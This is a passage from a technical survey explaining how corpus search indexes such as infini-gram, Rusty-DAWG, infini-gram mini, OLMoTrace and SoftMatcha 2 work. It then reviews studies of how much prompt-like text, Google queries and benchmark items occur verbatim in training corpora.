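Once researchers have a reference corpus, the simplest check is whether a given phrase occurs in it. Reading the whole corpus for every phrase is too slow. A disk that reads a gigabyte per second would take more than three hours to read Dolma's 11.5 terabytes, and a single prompt contains many phrases. Search tools therefore process the corpus once to build an index, a data structure that lets them find where a phrase occurs without rereading the corpus. The main designs trade disk space against speed, and one of them also finds similar phrases.

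### A suffix array built by hand

Most of these tools use a suffix array or a compressed relative of one. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The text "banana" has six suffixes, and an end marker, written $, adds a seventh. Here they are in alphabetical order, with $ before the letters:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 7 | a |
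| 2 | a$ | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana$ | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana$ | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana$ | 1 | $ |
| 6 | na$ | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana$ | 3 | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The suffixes themselves take up no extra space, because a program can read them from the text. (The last column matters only for the compressed index described further on.)

Every phrase in the text begins at least one suffix, and sorting puts all the suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "an", a program therefore needs to find only the first and last rows that begin with it, which it does by binary search. It starts in the middle, at row 4. That row, "anana$", begins with "an", so the first match is either row 4 or a row above it. Row 2, "a$", sorts before "an", so the program checks row 3, which matches and is therefore the first. A second search finds that row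 4 is the last match. The phrase occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2.

Each step halves the number of rows left to search, so seven rows need at most three steps and a trillion rows need about 40.

The same ordering gives the longest match for a phrase that is missing from the text. "Banal" would belong between rows 4 and 5. It shares no opening letters with "anana$" and four with "banana$", so the longest opening part of it that occurs in the text is "bana". Because the rows are sorted, no other row can share more opening letters with "banal" than the better match of these two neighbours.

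### Infini-gram

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and the older web corpus C4, which together hold 5 trillion tokens. It sorts sequences of tokens instead of letters, and a separator between documents keeps matches from running from one into the next. Each token takes up 7 bytes: 2 for the token's number, enough for a vocabulary of up to about 65,000 tokens, and 5 for its entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10 terabytes. Building it took two days on one machine with 128 processors.

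Older methods listed every n-gram in a table with its count. For a corpus of this size, a table of 5-grams alone would take 28 terabytes, and it couldn't be used to count longer phrases. A suffix array works for phrases of any length. On RedPajama, infini-gram counts a phrase in about 20 milliseconds whether it has 2 tokens or 1,000, because most of that time is spent reading from scattered places on the disk. The search needs no GPU, and it needs little memory because the index stays on disk.

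Building a suffix array takes a lot of memory, so Liu and colleagues split large corpora into parts called shards, index each one separately and add up the counts. Researchers can combine indexes of different corpora in the same way, as long as the indexes use the same tokenizer. They can also subtract counts. With one index for all of Dolma and another for its Reddit posts, they can subtract a phrase's Reddit count from its total count to find how often it occurs outside Reddit.

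A researcher measuring novelty usually wants the longest match at each point in a text as well as the count of one phrase. Infini-gram finds the longest run of tokens that ends at a given point and occurs in the corpus. It tries runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 tokens and so on until the count reaches zero. If a run of 8 occurs and a run of 16 does not, it tries 12, and keeps halving the gap. At the next token the match can be at most one token longer than before, so most of the search can be skipped. On RedPajama, a lookup takes 135 milliseconds for an isolated token but 20 milliseconds per token in a continuous text. At 20 milliseconds per token, the average LMSYS-Chat-1M prompt of 69.5 tokens takes 1.4 seconds, and an agent's input of 20,020 tokens takes nearly seven minutes.

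Other researchers have since built searchable indexes of more specialised corpora. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexes 1.3 billion news articles from a Common Crawl archive that starts in August 2016.

### The word graph in Rusty-DAWG

Merrill and colleagues built Rusty-DAWG for their study of the Pile. It uses a compacted directed acyclic word graph, which is a network of states joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a token. Every phrase in the corpus is a path from the starting state, and phrases that always continue in the same way share a state. Compacting the graph replaces each chain of arrows that never branches with a single arrow, which cuts memory use by about half.

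To check a text, the program follows one arrow per token and tracks the length of the current match. If no arrow fits the next token, it follows a failure arc to the state for a shorter ending of the match and tries again from there.

Suppose the corpus is "hello" and "world", each letter is a token, and the query is "lorld". The program matches "l" and then "lo", which occurs in "hello". The corpus has no "lor", so a failure arc drops the l and leads to the state for "o". This state has an arrow for r because "or" occurs in "world", and the match grows to "or", "orl" and "orld". The match lengths at the five letters are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. These lengths are enough to work out n-novelty for every n, because an n-gram occurs in the corpus exactly when the match length at its last letter is at least n.

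The time to search the graph depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus, whereas a binary search takes longer as the corpus grows. But the graph needs 29 bytes per token, about four times as much as a suffix array. Merrill and colleagues divided the Pile into 30 shards, each with a 327-gigabyte graph, for a total of 9.8 terabytes. They built the graphs in memory on 30 machines in 24 hours.

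The gain in speed is modest. Rusty-DAWG processed between 100 and 1,000 tokens per second on fairly cheap disks. Infini-gram takes 12 milliseconds per token of continuous text on the Pile, or about 80 tokens per second, though on different hardware. A corpus ten times larger adds three or four steps to a binary search of about 40, but it makes the graph roughly ten times larger. At 29 bytes per token, a graph of the 5 trillion tokens that infini-gram covers would need 145 terabytes, compared with 35 for the suffix array. For corpora of this size, the suffix array is usually the better choice.

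### The FM-index in infini-gram mini

Even a suffix array is expensive to store for the whole web. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), an index of that size would cost around $500,000 a month with earlier methods. Xu and colleagues reduced the storage with infini-gram mini, which uses the FM-index, a compressed structure common in genetics.

The FM-index relies on the last column of the "banana" table, which lists the character before each suffix. From top to bottom, this column is "annb$aa", the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the text. The transform contains the same characters as the original text in a different order, and the original can be recovered from it. It also compresses well. In a long English text, for example, most suffixes that begin with "he " follow a t, so the transform contains long runs of t.

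The transform also allows a search without the original text, because the n's appear in the same order in the last column as they do at the start of the sorted suffixes. The first n in the last column is the n that begins row 6, and the second is the n that begins row 7. This holds for every letter, since both columns order the copies of a letter by the text that follows them. A program can use this to search for a phrase from its last letter to its first, which is called backward search. For "ana" it works like this:

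1. The last letter is a, and the suffixes that begin with a are in rows 2 to 4.
2. The next letter to the left is n. In rows 2 to 4 the last column reads n, n, b. These are the first and second n in the column, so they lead to the first and second rows that begin with n, which are rows 6 and 7. Both begin with "na".
3. The next letter is a. Rows 6 and 7 both have an a in the last column. These are the second and third a in the column, because the first is in row 1. They lead to the second and third rows that begin with a, which are rows 3 and 4. Two rows are left, so "ana" occurs twice.

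The index can therefore leave out the text and most of the suffix array. Infini-gram mini stores the transform in a compressed form that gives common characters shorter codes, and it keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. The program works out a missing entry by stepping back through the text until it reaches a stored one. For example, suppose the index stores the starting position of row 7 but not that of row 3. Row 3 has the second n in its last column, which leads to row 7. Row 7 starts at position 3, so row 3 must start one character later, at position 4.

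Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text: the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. The index takes 37 terabytes, or 0.44 times the size of the text. It took 99 days to build on one machine, and would have taken 19 hours on 137 machines. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Storing fewer entries of the suffix array could shrink the index to as little as 0.26 times the size of the text, but would slow searches.

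Liu describes infini-gram mini's index as twelve times smaller than the original infini-gram's. That figure seems to be based on a suffix array over single bytes, which needs 6 bytes for each byte of text, but infini-gram indexes tokens, most of which cover several bytes. At 7 bytes per token, infini-gram's index of the Pile's 380 billion tokens takes about 2.7 terabytes. Infini-gram mini's takes 0.59 terabytes, so it is between four and five times smaller on this corpus.

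Infini-gram mini is slower than the original infini-gram because every character of a phrase requires more reads from scattered places on the disk. Liu measured 0.7 seconds to count a 100-byte phrase in the Pile, compared with 13 milliseconds for infini-gram. In DCLM-baseline, which is much larger, counting a 1,000-byte phrase took 25 seconds. Showing the text around a match is also slow because the program has to rebuild it character by character, which took up to 4.5 seconds for a 3,000-byte passage. Searching for documents that contain two separate phrases is impractical with infini-gram mini, although the original infini-gram does it efficiently.

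### How OLMoTrace finds matches for a whole text

The tools described so far look up a phrase that someone has chosen. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes a whole text and finds the phrases worth looking up. It compares a response by one of Ai2's OLMo models with everything the model trained on, including post-training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, this is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system was built for model responses, but the matching would work just as well on a user's prompt.

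OLMoTrace first finds the longest match in the training text starting at each token of the response. As in the "banal" example, it searches an infini-gram index for everything from that token to the end of the response, which almost never occurs in full, and compares that text with its two neighbours in the sorted order. This takes only one search per token, and the searches can run in parallel.

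Many of the matches lie inside longer ones, so OLMoTrace next keeps only the maximal matches. Suppose the text includes "the size of a coaster" and the longest match from "the" is "the size of a". The match from "size" is then at least "size of a". If it ends there, OLMoTrace discards it because the first match already contains it. If the match from "of" is "of a coaster", OLMoTrace keeps it because it extends past the end of the first match. Matches must also begin and end with whole words, and they cannot continue past a full stop or a line break, so a paragraph copied in full produces at least one match for each sentence.

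Most of what remains is ordinary wording, such as "one of the most". To find the more distinctive matches, OLMoTrace multiplies the training-data frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products. A phrase of five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus has a product of 10⁻¹⁰. A phrase of two tokens that each occur once per million tokens has a product of 10⁻¹², so it ranks higher despite being shorter. OLMoTrace keeps a number of matches equal to 5% of the response's token count, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens.

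An earlier version kept the longest matches instead. When the researchers switched to rarity, GPT-4o's average relevance rating for the first document shown rose from 1.56 to 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3.

OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens, which is close to what the hardware should allow. By Liu's calculation, each token needs 960 disk reads (40 steps, with two reads each, in 12 shards), and the disks can do 80,000 reads per second.

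OLMoTrace hides most of its matches to keep the display readable, so the highlighted share of a response does not measure how much of the response occurs in the training data. A researcher who wants to compute novelty needs the complete list of matches from before OLMoTrace ranks them. A match also does not show that the model wrote a phrase because of the document that contains it.

### Similar words in SoftMatcha 2

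Exact search can miss phrases that differ from the query by a single letter. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-Edu for "olympics gold medalist" and found 838 exact matches. But "olympic gold medalist", without the s, occurs 95,816 times, and "olympic gold medallist" another 22,506 times. SoftMatcha 2 finds all of these in one search because it also accepts similar words, extra words and missing words.

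It represents each word as a vector and compares the query with a candidate phrase word by word. If cᵢ is the cosine between the vectors of the two words in position i, the similarity of the phrases is

1 − log_β [1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)]

with β set to 10,000. The result stays close to the lowest of the cosines but falls a little further for every other word that differs. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosines are 0.63 and 0.85, and the similarity is 0.62. An inserted or missing word multiplies the score by a factor below 1. The penalty is small for words such as "the", which carry little information, so "importance of machine learning" scores 0.85 against "importance of the machine learning".

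A query can have too many possible variants to look up one by one. If each word had 100 acceptable substitutes, a three-word phrase would have a million variants and a five-word phrase ten billion. Nearly all of these never occur in the corpus, so SoftMatcha 2 eliminates them as early as it can. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each of these with words similar to "gold" and looks up the resulting pairs. If a pair is missing from the corpus, every longer phrase that begins with it must be missing too, so the program doesn't look those phrases up. It adds words similar to "medal" only to the pairs it found.

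To save more work, the program keeps a list in memory of which short combinations of very common words occur, so it can check them without reading the disk. Once a partial phrase has 50 or fewer occurrences, the program reads those passages directly instead of trying more words. With all of this pruning, each extra word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.17 without it. Ten extra words therefore multiply the number of lookups by about 4,000 instead of 14 million.

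Each lookup also has to be fast, so SoftMatcha 2 keeps a thinned-out copy of its sorted list in memory. Like the guide words at the top of a dictionary's pages, the copy shows which block of the full list to read, so a lookup needs one disk read instead of dozens. On the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95% of exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same machine. For searches that allowed similar words, 95% finished within 278 milliseconds. But the design sets a maximum phrase length when the index is built, and the English test queries had at most ten tokens. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text, and the test machine had about a terabyte of memory.

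A phrase can score as highly similar to the query and mean something different. For the query "olympics gold medalist", "Olympics silver medalist" scores 0.848, while "olympic gold medallist", which has the same meaning, scores only 0.82. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, even if swapping them makes a sentence false. A soft match is therefore good evidence that the corpus contains a phrase of the same form, but weaker evidence that it contains the same content.

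### How the tools compare

| Tool | Type of index | Text indexed | Index size relative to text | Speed | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Suffix array over tokens | 5 trillion tokens | About 2× | 20 ms per count | Identical tokens |
| Rusty-DAWG | Compacted word graph | 334 billion tokens | About 7.5× | 100–1,000 tokens per second | Identical tokens |
| Infini-gram mini | FM-index over bytes | 83 TB | 0.44× | 0.4 s for 10 bytes, 25 s for 1,000 | Identical bytes |
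| OLMoTrace | Infini-gram's | 4.6 trillion tokens | As infini-gram | 4.5 s per response | Identical tokens, whole words |
| SoftMatcha 2 | Suffix array and word vectors | 1.4 trillion tokens | 3.2×, with the text | 0.3 s per phrase | Similar, extra or missing words |

The size ratios for infini-gram and Rusty-DAWG are for the Pile, and the speeds come from different machines and corpora. Infini-gram is usually the most practical choice for measuring the n-novelty of many prompts because it is fast and its index is still manageable in size for a few trillion tokens. Infini-gram mini is better for checking a smaller number of phrases against as much of the web as possible.

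### Where exact search breaks

Tokenization causes some search failures. In many tokenizers, "hob" at the start of a text and "hob" after a space are different tokens, so a search for a phrase from the middle of a sentence may find no match unless the query includes the space before it. A token index also works with only one tokenizer, so Liu and colleagues had to build three versions of infini-gram's index to compare three groups of models with different tokenizers. Infini-gram mini avoids both problems by indexing bytes, but it also counts "hob" inside "hobby".

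Capital letters and punctuation cause similar trouble. Yoneda and colleagues found a test question about "dc and ac" in electric circuits that appears in FineWeb-Edu with "DC and AC", which a case-sensitive search misses. Converting both the corpus and the query to lower case solves this, but it also makes "US" match "us". Spelling mistakes are harder to fix, and they do more damage when the n-grams are longer. A sentence of 19 words contains ten 10-grams, and the tenth word is in all of them. One typo in that word makes the sentence 100% new at n = 10, even if the rest of it appears on thousands of web pages.

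Changed details can hide a precedent in the same way. One problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. FineWeb-Edu contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. SoftMatcha 2 found this match, but it compares individual words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". None of these tools can match a paraphrase that also changes the word order, so they cannot link a forum post about a burnt worktop to the prompt about Dorota's scorch mark.

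Program code has its own version of the problem, because programmers can choose almost any names for their variables. These two lines of Python do the same thing:

`for item in basket: total += item.price`

`for x in cart: s += x.cost`

If each name and symbol is one token, the lines share no pair of neighbouring tokens, because every pair includes a changed name. Exact search would therefore treat the second line as new in a corpus that contains only the first. Word vectors are unlikely to help much, since "item" and "x" have little in common in ordinary text. Replacing every name with a placeholder in both the corpus and the query would restore the match, but would also make much unrelated code look identical.

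## How much ordinary text and how many real questions appear verbatim

Researchers have searched training corpora and large samples of the web for text from Reddit posts, scientific papers, film reviews, everyday sentences and trivia questions. Nearly every two-token sequence in these texts also appears in the sources searched, but hardly any ten-token sequence does. Nobody seems to have published the same check for chatbot prompts, so the closest evidence comes from questions people typed into Google.

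### From match lengths to n-novelty

Rusty-DAWG finds, at each token of a text, the longest run that ends there and occurs in the corpus. This run is called the longest matched suffix. Merrill and colleagues give these matches for the query "lloyd" from earlier, with $ marking the end of each document in the corpus "hello$world$":

| Letter of the query | l | l | o | y | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
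| Longest match ending there | l | ll | llo | none | d |
| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

To get the n-novelty from these lengths, one counts the positions where the match is shorter than n. The first n − 1 positions come too early in the text to end an n-gram, so one subtracts them:

n-novelty = [positions with a match shorter than n − (n − 1)] / [number of tokens − (n − 1)]

For n = 3, four of the five positions have a match shorter than 3. Subtracting 2 leaves two new 3-grams, "loy" and "oyd", out of three, which is the 67% given earlier. (One sentence in the body of the paper defines n-novelty the other way round, as the share of n-grams that do occur in the corpus. The abstract, the example and the formula all use the share that doesn't.)

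The mean match length for "lloyd" is 7/5 = 1.4. It summarizes the whole novelty curve, because the match lengths add up to the number of n-grams of every size in the text that also occur in the corpus. For "lloyd", these are four 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram, for a total of seven. The mean is very sensitive to copying, though, because a copied passage of 100 tokens contains 5,050 n-grams and so adds at least that much to the sum.

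### Why long n-grams are nearly always new

Suppose a writer has only four equally likely choices for each token. There are then about a million possible 10-token sequences and 1.1 trillion possible 20-token sequences. The Pile has 334 billion tokens, so at least two-thirds of those 20-token sequences must be missing from it.

Merrill and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument. They assume that at least 90% of the tokens in an n-gram carry 1.8 bits of uncertainty or more (2 bits correspond to four equally likely choices). The 1.8 figure comes from how well the best models predicted the Pile. On this assumption, almost all n-grams of 23 or more tokens should be new unless somebody copied them.

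Real writing becomes new at much shorter lengths. One reason is that 1.8 bits is a model's uncertainty about a token given all the text before it. A 10-gram from the middle of a text lacks that context, so its first few tokens are much harder to predict.

Merrill and colleagues took 500 Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete and checked the first 1,000 tokens of each against the Pile. They found that 5% of the 2-grams, 98% of the 10-grams and practically all of the 100-grams were new. The mean match length was 4.74 tokens, and the longest match was 66 tokens. The curves for Reddit and for the papers looked much the same, despite the differences between the two kinds of writing.

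### Copies and boilerplate

The result depends heavily on using newer text. Merrill and colleagues also tested the Pile's validation set, documents that its creators held back from training. Of the 500 documents sampled, 2.4% occurred whole in the training set, 13.6% shared a 100-gram with it and 25.0% shared a 50-gram. The mean match length was 29.94 tokens, more than six times the figure for newer text. The 12 documents with complete copies add about 12 tokens to that mean, because the match length in a copied document rises from 1 to 1,000.

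Merrill and colleagues treat these copies as contamination and prefer the newer text as a baseline for original writing. There is less reason to exclude copies when measuring deployment inputs, since users paste in a lot of widely copied text. For example, the Pile contains one 64-token stretch of the Apache licence, a standard notice at the top of software files, about 45,000 times. A programmer who pastes a file into a chatbot may send this notice followed by code that nobody else has seen. The file's mean match length would then depend mostly on the length of the notice, so the median or the full curve would be more informative.

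Text written by language models matches training text somewhat more often than human writing does, which is relevant to agents because they repeatedly reread their own output. Merrill and colleagues generated text with Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, and found that 93% of its 10-grams were new, meaning absent from the Pile, compared with 98% for human writing. When the model always chose the most likely next token, only 69% were new. Larger models also repeated more, with a mean match length of 4.18 tokens for the smallest Pythia model and 6.19 for the largest. However, Pythia-12B's 2-grams were new more often than those in human writing, at 8% compared with 5%.

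### Predicting the next token from the longest match

A text made up almost entirely of new 10-grams can still be fairly predictable from the corpus. Liu and colleagues tested this with infini-gram on 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. At each point in a document, they took the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text and checked which tokens followed it there. They counted a prediction as correct if the document's actual next token followed that run more than half the time.

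The predictions were correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a conventional 5-gram model, which uses only the four preceding tokens. Accuracy was higher for longer matches, exceeding 75% when the match had at least 15 tokens. It was also 75% when the training text contained only one continuation, which was the case for more than half of all tokens.

The matches averaged 8.1 tokens, which is between the two figures from Merrill and colleagues, as expected for validation text with its worst duplicates removed. Liu and colleagues also used a tokenizer that splits the Pile into more tokens, so the same matching phrase tends to contain slightly more tokens.

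Liu and colleagues found that the method is good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in" and names that have already begun, but bad at predicting the first token of a name. The new material in a text is therefore concentrated in places such as the start of a name. In the prompt about the deposit, a corpus search could probably predict the "back" in "asking for it back", but not "Dorota" or "coaster".

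### Whole sentences

Short everyday sentences are a partial exception, because many of them occur whole in training text. Barmina and colleagues needed prompts that the models they were studying had not trained on, so they searched the training data for 2,000 English sentences from Tatoeba, a collection of volunteer-written example sentences. They discarded 826, or 41%, because the complete sentence occurred in Dolma 3. In the training set from the Common Pile, the number was 358, or 18%.

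Dolma 3 has about 13 times as many tokens as that training set, but size is probably not the only reason for the difference. The Common Pile contains only openly licensed and public-domain text, so it leaves out much of the web's small talk. Barmina and colleagues also searched for 2,000 Danish sentences in a Danish corpus of only 6.8 billion tokens and found 336 of them (17%) verbatim. That is almost the same share as in the Common Pile, which is nearly 70 times as large. The sentences were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the kind of text in a corpus matters a great deal.

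The 41% is easy to over-interpret because Tatoeba's sentences are mostly short and its contributors write them to be typical. Tatoeba is also a public website, so some matches may be copies of its own pages rather than independent uses of the same words. Barmina and colleagues point out that their prompts are not a sample of what real users ask. The sentences they kept, together with a second set from sources outside the training data, still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpora on average, and the longest shared run was 49 tokens.

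Longer pieces of writing look much more novel. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 for passages from more recent human writing, namely short stories and answers to questions from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. For each text, they measured the share of characters in matching strings of at least 50 characters, about eight or nine English words. The median was zero for all three kinds of writing, so at least half of the texts contained no such string. Almost all of them contained a matching string of 30 characters, though.

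The mean overlap for the film reviews was above 7%, even though the median was zero. Aerni and colleagues attribute this to plagiarism by some reviewers. A few heavily copied texts can therefore produce a substantial average for a collection in which most texts have no overlap. The same could easily happen with prompts, since some users type their own words and others paste in a whole exam paper.

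### Questions that people typed into Google

The best evidence on real requests comes from Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They looked up three sets of questions in the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, leaving out its books for copyright reasons. The sets were real Google queries (NQ-Open), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions from conversations about a given passage (CoQA). Every individual token in the questions occurred in the corpus, but many short combinations of tokens did not.

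| Share of n-grams missing from RedPajama | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.06% | 4.79% | 21.09% | 44.44% |
| TriviaQA | 0.03% | 3.33% | 14.97% | 31.99% |
| CoQA | 0.02% | 1.56% | 9.40% | 24.80% |

Nearly half of the 5-grams in ordinary Google queries were missing from a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the missing phrases are not obscure, such as "asked king to send him" from CoQA. They conclude that models must combine familiar pieces in new ways much more often than people commonly assume.

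That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages partly reflect how people type. People rarely use capital letters in a search box, and the missing phrases from NQ-Open are in lower case. One is "ondon finished being built", from a question about the Tower of London. The tokenizer apparently splits lower-case "london" into "l" and "ondon", so a web page with "London finished being built" would not count as a match. A missing 2-gram, "gium invade", seems to come from "belgium" in the same way. Models do receive names in lower case, but that doesn't make a question unusual.

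Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o extract or paraphrase the key phrases in each question. In NQ-Open, 55.48% of these phrases never occurred, even when the researchers tried several variants of capitalisation and spacing. But the missing phrases include "macos operating system", which surely appears on the web as "macOS operating system". Others may be GPT-4o's wording rather than the user's, such as "completion of tower of london" for a question about when the tower was "finished being built". The key-phrase figures are therefore weaker evidence than the n-gram figures.

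These percentages are also not directly comparable with those from Merrill and colleagues, who found that 5% of 2-grams were new, about 80 times the share for NQ-Open. RedPajama is roughly four times as large as the Pile, which explains some of the gap. The rest is probably because scientific papers and Reddit posts contain formulas, links and usernames that produce odd pairs of tokens, while most questions consist of common words. N-grams also vary in how much text they cover. In the tokenizer that Zhang and colleagues used, the word "Manifesto" is three tokens, so it counts as a 3-gram.

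### Whether rare wording goes with wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues collected these counts to test whether the counts could predict a model's mistakes. They had two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer the questions and compared the answers with reference answers. Both models had trained on the corpus that the researchers searched, so the reference corpus was unusually close to the models' actual training data.

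They report the results as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the AUC of the question's n-gram counts was about 0.6. For CoQA, the counts had no measurable relationship to correctness, probably because the model can find the answer in the passage it receives. The probability that the model gave to its own answer predicted correctness better than any of the question counts.

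Using n-gram counts along with an answer's probability sometimes made it easier to tell whether the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify answers through a series of yes-or-no tests, on sets of answers that were half right and half wrong. Some trees used only the answer's probability, and others also used n-gram counts and the question's probability. With trees of up to seven levels, the added features raised accuracy from 55.2% to 73.3% on NQ-Open, from 75.8% to 77.8% on TriviaQA and from 70.1% to 70.5% on CoQA.

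The large gain on NQ-Open is less reliable than it looks. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between random splits of the data. With the smaller model and a looser definition of a correct answer, the extra information reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 54.8%. In one tree, the counts also helped by isolating 57 wrong responses in which the model had produced something like a bare "Q:" instead of an answer. This is useful for catching formatting failures but is unrelated to how new the questions were.

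### Searches that nobody has made before

People make more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, and 15% of each day's searches have never been made before, according to a Google executive (*Debbie Weinstein's remarks at OMR Germany*). That is about 2 billion new searches a day. The share fell from 25% in 2007 to 15% by 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). It has barely changed since. Google's John Mueller had expected AI to raise it, but said that it still comes out at around 15% whenever Google recalculates it (Search Engine Journal, *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*).

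Unlike the share of missing n-grams, this figure compares whole queries with earlier queries, so a search can be new to Google even if its exact words are the title of a web page. It also counts every search separately, which gives popular queries a lot of weight. Suppose that 85 people search for "weather" and 15 others each type a different new query. Then 15% of the searches are new, but 15 of the 16 distinct queries are. The share of new queries among distinct queries must therefore be higher than 15%, perhaps by a lot.

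Chat prompts should also be new more often than searches because they are longer. Google reports that the average query in AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search, is three times as long as a traditional search query. The average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M is 69.5 tokens, which is probably longer still. Few prompts of that length can have appeared before word for word, apart from greetings, templates and copied questions.

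### The missing study of chat prompts

No published study seems to have searched a training corpus for the user prompts in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Aerni and colleagues came closest when they searched a collection of web text for the models' replies from 58,164 WildChat conversations and 14,675 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. The overlap was similar to that in their own tests, where 7% to 15% of the characters in a model's answers belonged to matching strings of at least 50 characters. They used the prompts only to discount matches that a model might have copied from the user.

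Searching an index for 10,000 prompts of average length from LMSYS-Chat-1M would take roughly four hours at infini-gram's speed of about 20 milliseconds per token. Infini-gram already has an index of Dolma, whose web pages are older than both chat collections, so any matching page would predate the prompt. Researchers would need to count templates separately and report results with and without case-sensitive matching, since either could change the results considerably.

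## How much benchmark text appears in web corpora

Nobody seems to have searched a training corpus for chat prompts, but researchers have often searched for benchmarks, the published sets of test questions used to compare models. They worry about contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, because a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Most benchmarks are also public lists of questions with known answers, which makes it easy to check which items are in the corpus and whether the model does better on them. The share of a benchmark found in the corpus ranges from none to most of it, depending on the benchmark, the corpus and the matching rule.

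### GPT-3's rule and its successors

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established a method that later work followed. OpenAI's researchers had tried to delete test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged items.

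The rule was deliberately broad, and it flagged over half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks and over 90% in three reading tests. In every match the researchers inspected from those three tests, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. The rule also flagged 25% of a German–English translation test, mostly because of news snippets that appeared in one language without a translation. But 132 items from Winograd, a set of pronoun puzzles, were in the data in a different format. Most scores barely changed without the flagged items, so the researchers concluded that either the rule overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect.

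Many later developers measured how much of an item matched instead of looking for a single match. For PaLM, Google flagged items if more than 70% of their 8-grams occurred in the training data. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta counted the tokens in matches longer than 10 tokens, allowing up to four mismatched tokens per match. It called an item clean if less than 20% of its tokens matched and dirty if at least 80% did.

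Some developers still use the 13-gram rule to clean training data. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) removed every synthetic textbook that shared even one 13-gram with a test, which eliminated 579 books, or about 0.07% of the corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar share, 0.13% of the 630 million documents in a version of DCLM. These are shares of the training data, so they can be tiny even when much of a test has leaked, especially since one document can contain many questions. For example, the 243 documents that *FLUX* removed matched 517 test items.

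### Infini-gram mini's rule

The largest public check uses infini-gram mini, the compressed index described earlier. Xu and colleagues take the 50-character string starting at each word of a test item, stopping when fewer than 50 characters remain, and look up each string in the corpus. The item's score is the share of strings that occur at least once. Using Llama 2's cutoffs, they call an item clean if its score is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or higher, and suspicious in between.

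Take this invented problem, which is 104 characters long:

> A ferry leaves the harbour at nine and sails north at twelve miles an hour. How far has it gone by noon?

The problem has 12 such strings, one starting at each word from "A" to "twelve". If a web page contains the whole problem, all 12 match and the item counts as dirty. If the page has "ten" instead of "twelve", only the strings that begin at "A" and "ferry" end before the changed word, so the score is 2/12, or 17%, and the item counts as clean. If the page instead has "midday" for "noon", only the last two strings fail, so the score is 83% and the item counts as dirty. Whether a one-word change hides a copy therefore depends on where the change falls.

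### Which tests turn up, and when

Xu and colleagues applied the rule to 24 benchmarks, using a sample of 1,000 items from the larger ones. The percentages of dirty items in the table come from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online bulletin that also covers six Common Crawl snapshots from 2025.

| Benchmark | Content | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | 2025 crawls, lowest to highest |
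|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading passages | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5–33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1–11.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0–13.5 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7–74.2 |
| AIME-2024 | Competition maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3–40.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0–0.1 |
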